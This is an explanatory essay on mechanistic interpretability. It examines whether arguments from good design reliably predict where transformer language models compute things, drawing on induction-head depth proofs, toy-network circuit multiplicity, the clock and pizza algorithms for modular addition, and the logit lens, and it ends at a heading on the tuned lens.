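# Arguments from good design about where neural networks compute things

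## What these arguments claim and how a transformer is laid out

In a design-rationale argument, someone infers that a function sits at a certain place in a neural network because that would be a sensible place to put it. Researchers who study trained networks often reason this way, much as a plumber in an unfamiliar house first looks for the shutoff valve where the water main comes in. This reasoning is especially tempting in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it.

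Somebody decided where to put the valve in the house, but nobody decided how a language model is arranged internally. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Training is a very long series of small numerical adjustments that together make the network better at predicting text. Whether this process puts functions where an engineer would put them is an empirical question, and discussing it requires knowing what places a network contains.

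### The layout of a transformer

Nearly all the models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but a rarer one such as "Wolverhampton" may be split into several, for example "Wol", "ver" and "hampton". A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors, one for each token position (the token's place in the text), then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

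Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel. For position i, a head calculates a weight A_ij for position i itself and for every earlier position j, by comparing the vectors at the two places. It then adds the following to the vector at i:

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. These matrices determine what information the head copies from one position and the form in which it adds that information to the other. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with its own row of artificial neurons, comes after attention and processes each position's vector separately.

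Attention and the MLP both add their output to the existing vector; neither overwrites it. If h_l stands for the vectors that enter layer l, and g_l for everything the layer computes from them, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + g_l(h_l)

and, over a network of L layers,

h_L = h_0 + g_0(h_0) + g_1(h_1) + … + g_(L−1)(h_(L−1)).

The final vector is thus the embedding plus the contribution of every layer. These formulas leave out some rescaling steps. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

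Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all interaction between layers passes. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can be the first to use something that layer 3 added. They also note that one could rotate the whole vector space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual numbers in the vector therefore have no special significance, so researchers look for directions in the space instead. The space is also crowded, because halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

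### The argument, premise by premise

With Wolverhampton as the example, a design-rationale argument runs like this:

1. To continue a text about Wolverhampton, the network has to join the pieces into a representation of the town.
2. The first few layers are the best place to do it, because everything later needs whole words.
3. Training finds good arrangements.
4. So the network joins the pieces in the first few layers.

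The fixed order of the layers gives this argument some force, since layers 1 to 19 can't use a result that first appears in layer 20. Experimental evidence also supports the conclusion. But the argument was just as plausible before anyone had that evidence, and it can fail at several points.

The network may not need the function at all. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do this with ordinary addition and carrying. The transformer instead learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers through waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. A search for the layer that does the carrying would have failed, because no layer did it.

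Which design is best also depends on the goal. A programmer joins word pieces once and early because duplicated code is hard to maintain. Training rewards better predictions but not tidiness. In an architecture where every layer adds to a sum, joining a word gradually over ten layers might not make predictions any worse.

The premise that training finds good arrangements has the least support. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. Even if all the premises are true, they show only that joining happens in the early layers. They don't show that it happens nowhere else, which matters to anyone who plans to ignore the other layers.

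A 2026 forum post, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, makes a similar argument to the Wolverhampton one, but a better one because it relies largely on the network's wiring rather than on taste. The post argues that a problem with several serial steps requires intermediate results, which should appear in the residual stream because it is the bottleneck between layers. It concludes that we should expect some kind of working memory, with the results stored as directions. But the wiring requires only that the information pass through the residual stream. The claim that it gathers in something like a working memory is an additional guess, and the claim about directions comes from a separate hypothesis about how networks encode things.

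### What "where" and "is there" can mean

"The pieces join in layer 2" locates a computation by its stage in the fixed order. A claim can also specify a token position. The joined word would presumably appear at "hampton", because attention at "Wol" can't use later tokens. Other claims name a component, such as a particular attention head or neuron, or a direction in the residual stream along which the town's identity appears.

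The layer where a researcher finds information can easily differ from the layer where the network computed it. Suppose a head in layer 2 adds the joined word to the residual stream and no later layer cancels it. A researcher who inspects layer 30 will find the word there, along the same direction, even though the network joined it in layer 2.

The function may also not match any unit on the wiring diagram. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over multiple layers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which scientists excluded every individually selective cell and could still tell what task an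 animal was doing from the joint activity of the remaining cells.

"Is there" is just as loose. It has at least four senses, and a different experiment goes with each.

| Sense | Typical experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Train a small classifier (a probe) to read the information from the activations, the numbers inside the network during a run | Whether the network uses the information |
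| Used | Change the information and see whether the output changes to match | What operation the part performs |
| Necessary | Remove or neutralise the part (ablation) and see whether the behaviour fails | Whether the damage comes from losing the function or from upsetting everything downstream |
| Sufficient | Supply the part's contribution alone and see whether the behaviour appears | Whether the network normally depends on this part |

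Many people have mistaken information that can be decoded from a network for information the network uses. Hu and colleagues point to language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and to findings that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call something a representation only if the information is readable, removing it hurts performance, and inserting it where it does not belong can make the network err in a predictable way. To test the last condition, one could copy the activations for Wolverhampton into a run about Norwich, a procedure known as activation patching, and check whether the model continues as if the text were about Wolverhampton.

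Necessity is also hard to test because disrupting one part of a system can change how other parts behave. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region disrupted the song at once, while permanent damage to it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that were still working. Transformers show a related effect in the opposite direction. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

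### Reasons found after the measurement

Suppose an experiment shows that a transformer combines the pieces of the word "Wolverhampton" in its first three layers. We could explain this by saying that everything later needs whole words. If the experiment had instead shown that this happens in layer 12, we could say that the same pieces can belong to different words, so a careful designer would wait for the context before committing. This style of reasoning can plausibly explain either result, so neither result supports it.

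A rationale deserves credit only if it is stated before the measurement, names the layers, and specifies what "is there" means, so that some possible outcome would count against it. A reason thought of afterwards can still be useful if it leads to a new prediction. For example, if joining is delayed until context is available, pieces that allow only one reading should join earlier than ambiguous ones. The explanation remains a guess until someone tests that prediction.

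This kind of argument is much older than language models. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used "design stance" to mean predicting what a thing will do from its functional design, whatever the state of its insides. For example, we can predict without opening a typewriter that its bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. The best chess computers of the day were too complicated to predict this way, so Dennett suggested assuming that their design was optimal, working out the best move, and expecting the machine to play it. Dennett called such predictions precarious because they fail wherever the design has a weakness.

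Dennett assumed good design in order to predict a system's outward behaviour while ignoring its insides. In a design-rationale argument, an interpretability researcher uses the same assumption to predict the insides. Even if the assumption predicts behaviour well, that gives little reason to trust it about the insides, because many different internal arrangements would produce the same chess move.

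The classic attack on arguments from good design came from biology. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into traits, explaining each trait as the optimal solution to some problem, and attributing any apparent flaw to a trade-off with other traits. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably appear when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics. The residual stream also produces spandrels. If a word's identity is readable in layer 30 merely because nothing has erased it, its presence there serves no purpose.

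Gould and Lewontin's best example is a study of bluebirds by Barash, who placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. Before laying, the returning male attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, his mate. He was much less aggressive afterward. Barash explained that a male has more to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin objected that the bird might simply have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have tested this by showing a male the dummy for the first time after laying. Another team repeated the study on a related species and found no aggression toward mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, and concluded that both results agreed with evolutionary theory.

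Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, defended the accused biologists. He conceded that one can always make up a plausible story without showing that it is true, but he saw the assumption of good design as a way to find questions to ask. A biologist who asks why a bird lays four eggs can suppose that four is better than three or five, then use calculations about food and survival to make predictions. A failed prediction suggests that the biologist has overlooked something. But the second bluebird team could also fairly be described as searching for an overlooked factor. The remaining disagreement is over whether repeated failure ever counts against the assumption of good design itself, or only against the latest story based on it.

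For work on transformers, the modest part of Dennett's defence is enough to justify using these arguments. A large model has far too many combinations of layer, position, component and direction to examine one by one, and thinking briefly about what a sensible designer would do suggests where to start. The resulting hypotheses are also far easier to test than those about bluebirds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat a run perfectly and intervene at any point, so there is little excuse for accepting a design argument without testing it.

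One easy test is to repeat an analysis on saved copies of the model from several stages of training, as Naomi Saphra recommends in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Saphra warns that a striking structure in a finished model may be left over from earlier in training, like the human tailbone, or may be a side effect that never did anything. Early in training, language models behave like simple tables of which words tend to follow which, and they learn linguistic patterns later. The test addresses the premise about training directly, although Saphra adds that causal claims still require interventions.

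### From a hunch to a test

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt (2020) argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition, and show how to use it better. Their first example, the claim that neurons which respond to one particular feature are the "foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to be proven wrong. An improved version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but shows little, because they might exist and do nothing. The next predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. Their "strong" version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a direction spread across many of them should do more harm than removing single ones.

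Their own subject shows why the effort is worthwhile. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated single neurons in image classifiers and found that networks with more selective neurons did not generalise better, and some did worse, even though neurons that respond to one class of object look important. This did not settle whether networks need selectivity, because ablation shows only what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks managed largely without selectivity, and some performed better.

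The hunch about Wolverhampton can be tested the same way. If the first three layers join the pieces of a word, then blocking attention between those pieces in these layers should spoil predictions that depend on split words and leave predictions that depend on comparable single-token words nearly unchanged. Blocking the same attention in layers 10 to 12 should have little effect. Similar damage in both cases would count against the claim that the early layers finish joining the pieces, even if there were good reasons to believe it.

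Even a test this specific assumes that "the joining" is one thing with one location. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the broader belief that a network divides into parts in one natural way, regardless of what the researcher wants to explain. They call this the One True Decomposition. One of their examples is sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. The number of features depends on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Many treat that as a defect to fix. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and that a decomposition should be judged by whether it helps someone understand, predict or intervene.

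Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains a unique underlying explanation of its own behaviour, and that a good account has to match the network's activations layer by layer. On that view, a question about where a network computes something has a definite answer, though they accept that how precise the answer should be depends on its purpose. If Williams and colleagues are right, someone who wants to edit what a model states about Wolverhampton and someone who wants to skip layers to save computation may need different answers about where the model combines the parts of the word, and both could be correct.

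## What the architecture forces and what it leaves open

Every transformer, however it was trained, has to run its layers in order and can't use later tokens at earlier positions. Layer 5 can't use a result that first appears in layer 20, even if the result appears at an earlier position. A model can get around this only when it is writing text, because it appends each token it produces to its own input. A result from layer 20 can then reach layer 5 at the next position, but only to the extent that the choice of token reveals it.

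We can't work out from these rules how many layers a task needs. That requires a proof that no smaller network could do the task, whatever its weights. Theorists have proved this for a few simple tasks.

### A task that one small layer cannot do

In the induction task, a sequence ends with a token that has appeared before, and the network must output whatever followed it last time. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the previous "a" came just before a "b", so the answer is "b". This is useful whenever a text repeats itself, for example when an unusual surname comes up a second time. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads.

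Two layers make the task easy. In the first layer, a head at every position copies in the identity of the preceding token. In the second, a head at the last position attends to a position labelled "preceded by a" and copies the token there. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, without any MLPs. The first head can attend based on position alone, and the second based on content alone.

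In a one-layer network, when the last position does its search, no position yet carries a label for its predecessor. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this difficulty into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose Alice has k secret bits and Bob wants to know the i-th one. If Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants and only she can send a message, she has to send at least k bits. They then write a sequence together, with Bob putting a "?" before the i-th bit, a 0 before every other bit, and another "?" at the end. The earlier "?" comes just before the bit Bob wants, so a network that can do the induction task will output that bit.

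In a one-layer network, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. Alice can work out her bits' part of this average, and Bob can work out the rest. For each head, Alice needs to send only her average vector and its total weight. With h heads, m numbers per vector and p bits per number, her message has at most C·h·m·p bits, where C is a constant. The message must have at least k bits, and a sequence of n tokens contains k = (n − 1)/2 secret bits, so

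h · m · p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C).

The size of a one-layer network must grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer network can keep the same number of heads and dimensions as the text gets longer, and its precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem leaves open whether a single layer as wide as GPT-3's could do the task. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, which output 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the heads output almost 200,000 bits in total, while the model reads at most 2,048 tokens. Training may be the greater obstacle, since Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which two-layer transformers learned a version of the task but one-layer transformers struggled.

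Small trained models divide the work in the expected way. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer models in which researchers cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the second layer's activations unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, to 99.98%, so by the end of training the first layer affected the output almost entirely through the second. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also contributed to the output directly. The design-rationale argument is right here, but a two-layer network has very few other places to put two steps when one depends on the other.

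### Steps are not layers

The induction task has two dependent steps and needs two layers, but k dependent steps do not always need k layers. In an earlier paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied a version of the task with several hops. After finding the token that followed the last occurrence, the network repeats the search from there. In the sequence above, the first hop leads to "b" and the second to "c". They proved that k hops need at most ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is six layers for 16 hops.

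This works because all positions compute at the same time. Once every position has found the target of its own first hop, it can look up that target's target, which puts it two hops ahead. The next layer takes it to four hops, and the one after that to eight. The researchers also trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. Six layers could handle up to 16 hops, five layers up to 8, and four layers up to 4, and the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate targets in the proof. An engineer might expect the tenth hop to happen in the tenth layer, but a model with only six layers can follow ten hops. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves something similar for other problems that look sequential, such as deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected. For these problems, the size of input that a transformer can handle grows exponentially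 with its number of layers.

Working ahead like this isn't always possible. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) study a task in which the network must apply L functions one after another. The text lists the functions in reverse order, and nearly all of them also need part of a query that appears only at the end. Earlier positions can't attend to the query, so they can't combine the functions in advance. A small network can do the task with L + 1 layers, but a network with L layers must grow in size as a power of the text's length. If positions could attend to later tokens, roughly log L layers would be enough, so the difficulty comes from the restriction on looking ahead.

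This result is also hard to apply to real models. For a text of n tokens, it excludes L-layer networks in which the product of the number of heads, the dimension of each head and the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For two layers and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06, and no real network is that small. The theorem shows how requirements grow as texts become extremely long, but it doesn't give a minimum number of layers for any model in use.

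Proofs that a certain number of layers is enough can also overestimate how many a task needs. In higher-order induction, the network has to match the last k tokens instead of one. Earlier researchers had proved that three layers are enough for every k, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two are.

### Counting the possible placements

Suppose we somehow knew that a model performs exactly two dependent steps, each within a single layer. In a 32-layer model, the number of ways to place them is

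C(32, 2) = (32 × 31)/2 = 496.

The order of the layers implies only that the first step isn't in the last layer and the second isn't in the first. Three steps have 4,960 possible placements. Some pairs of steps can share a layer, because the MLP comes after attention, and this would raise the two-step count to 528. These counts exclude networks that spread a step over several layers or perform it twice.

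A claim that both steps happen in the first few layers therefore needs support from something other than the architecture. People usually appeal to pressures that make training more likely to find some of these arrangements than others.

### Softer pressures

One of these pressures comes from the residual connections, the additions that carry each vector past every layer. A layer can leave a vector unchanged by adding zero. Without residual connections, it would have to learn to copy the vector. Because the residual stream can easily carry information to later layers, there is less pressure on the network to use it early.

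Another pressure is weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero during training. It works much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist used it, in the forum post *interpreting GPT*, to help explain why GPT-2's predictions seemed to improve gradually from layer to layer. Suppose that the network needs to change a vector by one unit in some direction. If one layer makes the whole change, its squared size is 1. If n layers each contribute 1/n, the total is

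n × (1/n)² = 1/n.

Spreading the change over 32 layers would cut the penalty by a factor of 32, so weight decay should favour many small changes over one large one.

This calculation assumes that each of the n layers already has the information it needs, that the layers' contributions point in the same direction, and that the size of each contribution is proportional to the size of the layer's weights. It also assumes that the penalty is strong enough to matter compared with the reward for better predictions.

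The last assumption often fails in a transformer. An attention head's output passes through two matrices, W_V and W_O, and weight decay applies to both. To reduce the output to 1/n, each matrix only has to shrink to 1/√n of its size. Each then has a squared size of 1/n, so the penalty is 2/n per layer and 2 over all n layers. A single layer that does everything with two full-size matrices also has a penalty of 2, so weight decay doesn't favor either arrangement. Many recent models have MLPs in which the effects of three matrices multiply. By roughly the same reasoning, spreading a change over eight of these layers would double the penalty. The original calculation holds only if the matrices' other uses already fix the size of all but one of them.

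Most current models normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length before each attention step and each MLP, so a contribution's effect on the next layer depends on its size relative to the whole stream. The stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. Adding one unit at a right angle turns a vector of length 10 by about six degrees, but a vector of length 50 by only about one degree. A later layer would have to add more to have the same immediate effect, so equal contributions may not minimise the weight-decay penalty. The rescaling steps also have multipliers, which developers often exempt from weight decay, so training can increase them to enlarge a layer's output without any penalty.

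It isn't clear whether weight decay spreads functions across layers, concentrates them in a few, or does neither. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different amounts of weight decay and comparing how many layers contribute to a given change.

### Networks small enough to check completely

If a network is small enough, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with tiny MLPs trained on logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either.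 The researchers counted 56 such formulas that would fit in a network of this depth.

They then tried two common strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can do the job alone, and then work out what its neurons mean. They searched every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.

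The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and look for the neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate location, the researchers changed the activations there and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Statisticians would call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even complete, error-free evidence doesn't single out one answer.

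One could object that these tests are too easy, since a circuit that works after everything else is removed may do little while the whole network is running. If a network has a unique underlying explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, stricter tests might find it. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring a justification for every part an explanation leaves out. But in their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

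The median number of explanations found with the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. The number fell as the researchers trained networks on more gates at once, up to four, and showed no clear change beyond that. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

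### Clock and pizza

Even if each network had only one explanation, similar networks might still work differently. The best-known example is modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic that a small transformer learned to do with waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. In the networks they analysed most closely, each number a becomes a point on a circle,

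(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

They described two algorithms that start from these points. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, much as we add three hours to ten o'clock and get one o'clock. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and determines which slice of the circle it falls in. They give each possible answer c a different score:

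clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula reflects a weakness in the algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three circles gave 91%.

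The two algorithms also suggest different places where the addition happens. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could rely on learned attention weights, as opposed to giving every position equal weight. Networks that could rely on them only a little mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those that could rely on them heavily mostly used the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks had to rely more on learned weights before they used the clock algorithm. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles.

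They also noticed spare circles that seemed designed to compensate for the pizza algorithm's weaknesses but contributed little to the final answer. They guessed that these circles had been useful early in training, before weight decay pruned them. If so, weight decay removed extra copies of a computation here, whereas nostalgebraist expected it to spread computations out.

Later research casts doubt on the distinction between clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared 703 trained networks and found that those with learned attention were almost the same as those with uniform attention. They also examined one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The input to its MLP had the disc-like shape expected of a pizza, and they concluded that true clocks don't arise naturally. Their sample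 is large and includes an original clock, so this case now gives only weak support to the idea that similar networks do the same thing in different places. The only type of network that clearly differed had an architecture that kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail we include when we describe them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these solutions are versions of one method, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, groups of neurons each narrow down the answer in a different way, and only the correct answer fits well with all the groups. This description covers transformers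 and plain MLPs of various depths because it leaves out implementation details, so it can't be used to determine which layer or component performs the computation.

### A layout that had to be imposed

*Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, found it surprisingly hard to train a network to do one step in each layer. This should be easy if it were the natural arrangement. The first task was to follow a chain of variables, each equal to an earlier one or its negative. The network instead learned to count the minus signs, which a single layer can do.

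The author then switched to combining rotations and reflections of a triangle, where the order matters. A network could do six of these operations in sequence with a table of 36 entries for each step, or memorise a single table of 46,656 answers. With ordinary training, which rewards predictions at every position, standard transformers never learned to go step by step. The author got them to do so by first rewarding only the final answer, with extra weight on longer problems, and then returning to ordinary training. Even then, success depended on the random starting weights.

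The best eight-layer model still didn't do one step per layer. Its six successive results became readable at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, though the second could be read at barely above chance. A comparison model with ordinary training showed none of these intermediate results, and its answer began to form at layer 3. The author concluded that this model had memorised the large table. But it could also have combined the operations in pairs and then combined the pairs, which would take about three rounds. The experiment can't rule this out because the author looked only for the results of working from left to right.

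This is one person's experiment on one artificial task, and the author warns that everything was very sensitive to the task and architecture. But the result fits the theorems about hops, since a network that can work in parallel gains little from taking one step at a time.

### What carries over to large models

The XOR experiment used small networks, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that passing the standard tests guarantees a unique explanation. The experiment doesn't show how often large networks have the same problem. The number of explanations rose with network size and fell with the number of tasks, and a language model is far larger and learns far more tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicts that a theory of realistic networks will fail in many small or handcrafted cases, so findings about toy networks may be equally unreliable as a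 guide to large ones. Méloux and colleagues respond that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different ones will add up to almost the same final vector. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, these small differences won't change it.

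Experiments on pretrained language models suggest the same conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested models with one to two billion parameters on questions that require an intermediate answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as France.

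Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. Neurons that can push a model towards "France" also aren't necessarily the ones the model normally uses to work out the country.

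Some of the variety may come from the search methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence they had seen before, much as in the induction task, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues compare the extra connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels, because they are by-products of the search.

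To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests told the two apart. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a case where equally defensible choices of method produced circuits that weren't interchangeable in function. Whether two circuits do the same thing therefore has to be tested each time. Different models may also rely on different mechanisms for the same ability, as *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found in several families of models with about a billion parameters. For a single model, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

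## Reading predictions from the middle layers

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses one matrix as both its embedding and its unembedding. In 2020 nostalgebraist applied this matrix to the vectors from the model's middle layers to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped early. This method is called the logit lens, after "logit", the term for a raw score before it becomes a probability.

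For the vector h_l that enters layer l, the lens computes

scores = W_U · norm(h_l)

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling step that comes before it. The logit lens shows what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

### An expectation about GPT-2

At each position, the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up as a prediction of the next one. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist writes that it would have seemed natural for early layers to look mostly like the input and late layers mostly like the output, with a gradual flip in the middle. This design is sensible because a model that might have to copy an unusual word later should keep that word intact until it has finished using it.

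In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the reading after a single layer already resembled the final prediction more than it resembled the input token, and it then moved smoothly towards the final prediction. The early guesses almost never looked like the input. Many were wrong but reasonable. After "an aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive". Others were nonsense, such as "Garland".

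Copying was the hardest case to explain. nostalgebraist gave the model a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and ended "Other times, when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the final "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The phrase "when people say" appears twice, so a simple rule for continuing repeated phrases would have been enough to find the answer. Yet according to the lens, the model lost the word and recovered it much later.

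Part of this surprise came from the measurement. nostalgebraist compared readings using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities, q, stands in for another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

The divergence, measured in bits, is very large when q gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under p. Suppose the final prediction is split equally between two words. The reading taken before the first layer puts nearly all its probability on the input token, so it might give each of those two words one chance in a trillion. The divergence is then about 39 bits. A reading that gave all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 15 bits. So a layer that only destroyed information about the input could seem to bring the reading much closer to the final prediction.

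Two readers suggested measuring against the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. They still showed a fast jump after the input rather than the expected gradual flip, but the jump was far smaller. The input had also not vanished as completely as it first seemed. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the example text stayed very high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not preserved well at their first appearance in another text.

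### How a lens can misread a vector

The logit lens relies on the assumption that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only two words, "tea" and "coffee", and its residual stream has two numbers. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for "tea" and the second as the score for "coffee". If we ignore the rescaling step, a final vector of (3, 1) gives "tea" a probability of 88%.

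Suppose that an earlier layer holds the same vector after a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The vector is then (−1, 3), and the logit lens gives "coffee" a probability of 98%. The rotated vector still contains all the information, because a later layer can restore the original by adding (4, −2). But the lens gives the wrong word a higher probability than it would give the right word if it read the original vector.

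nostalgebraist recognised that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and make the lens useless. The post relies on residual connections and weight decay to explain why this doesn't happen. Here they serve as design-rationale arguments about the lens itself, and they turned out not to hold for every model.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the logit lens on several models released after GPT-2. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. Judged by the logit lens, these models look rather like what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2. In an example from GPT-Neo, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text. In most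 layers of GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

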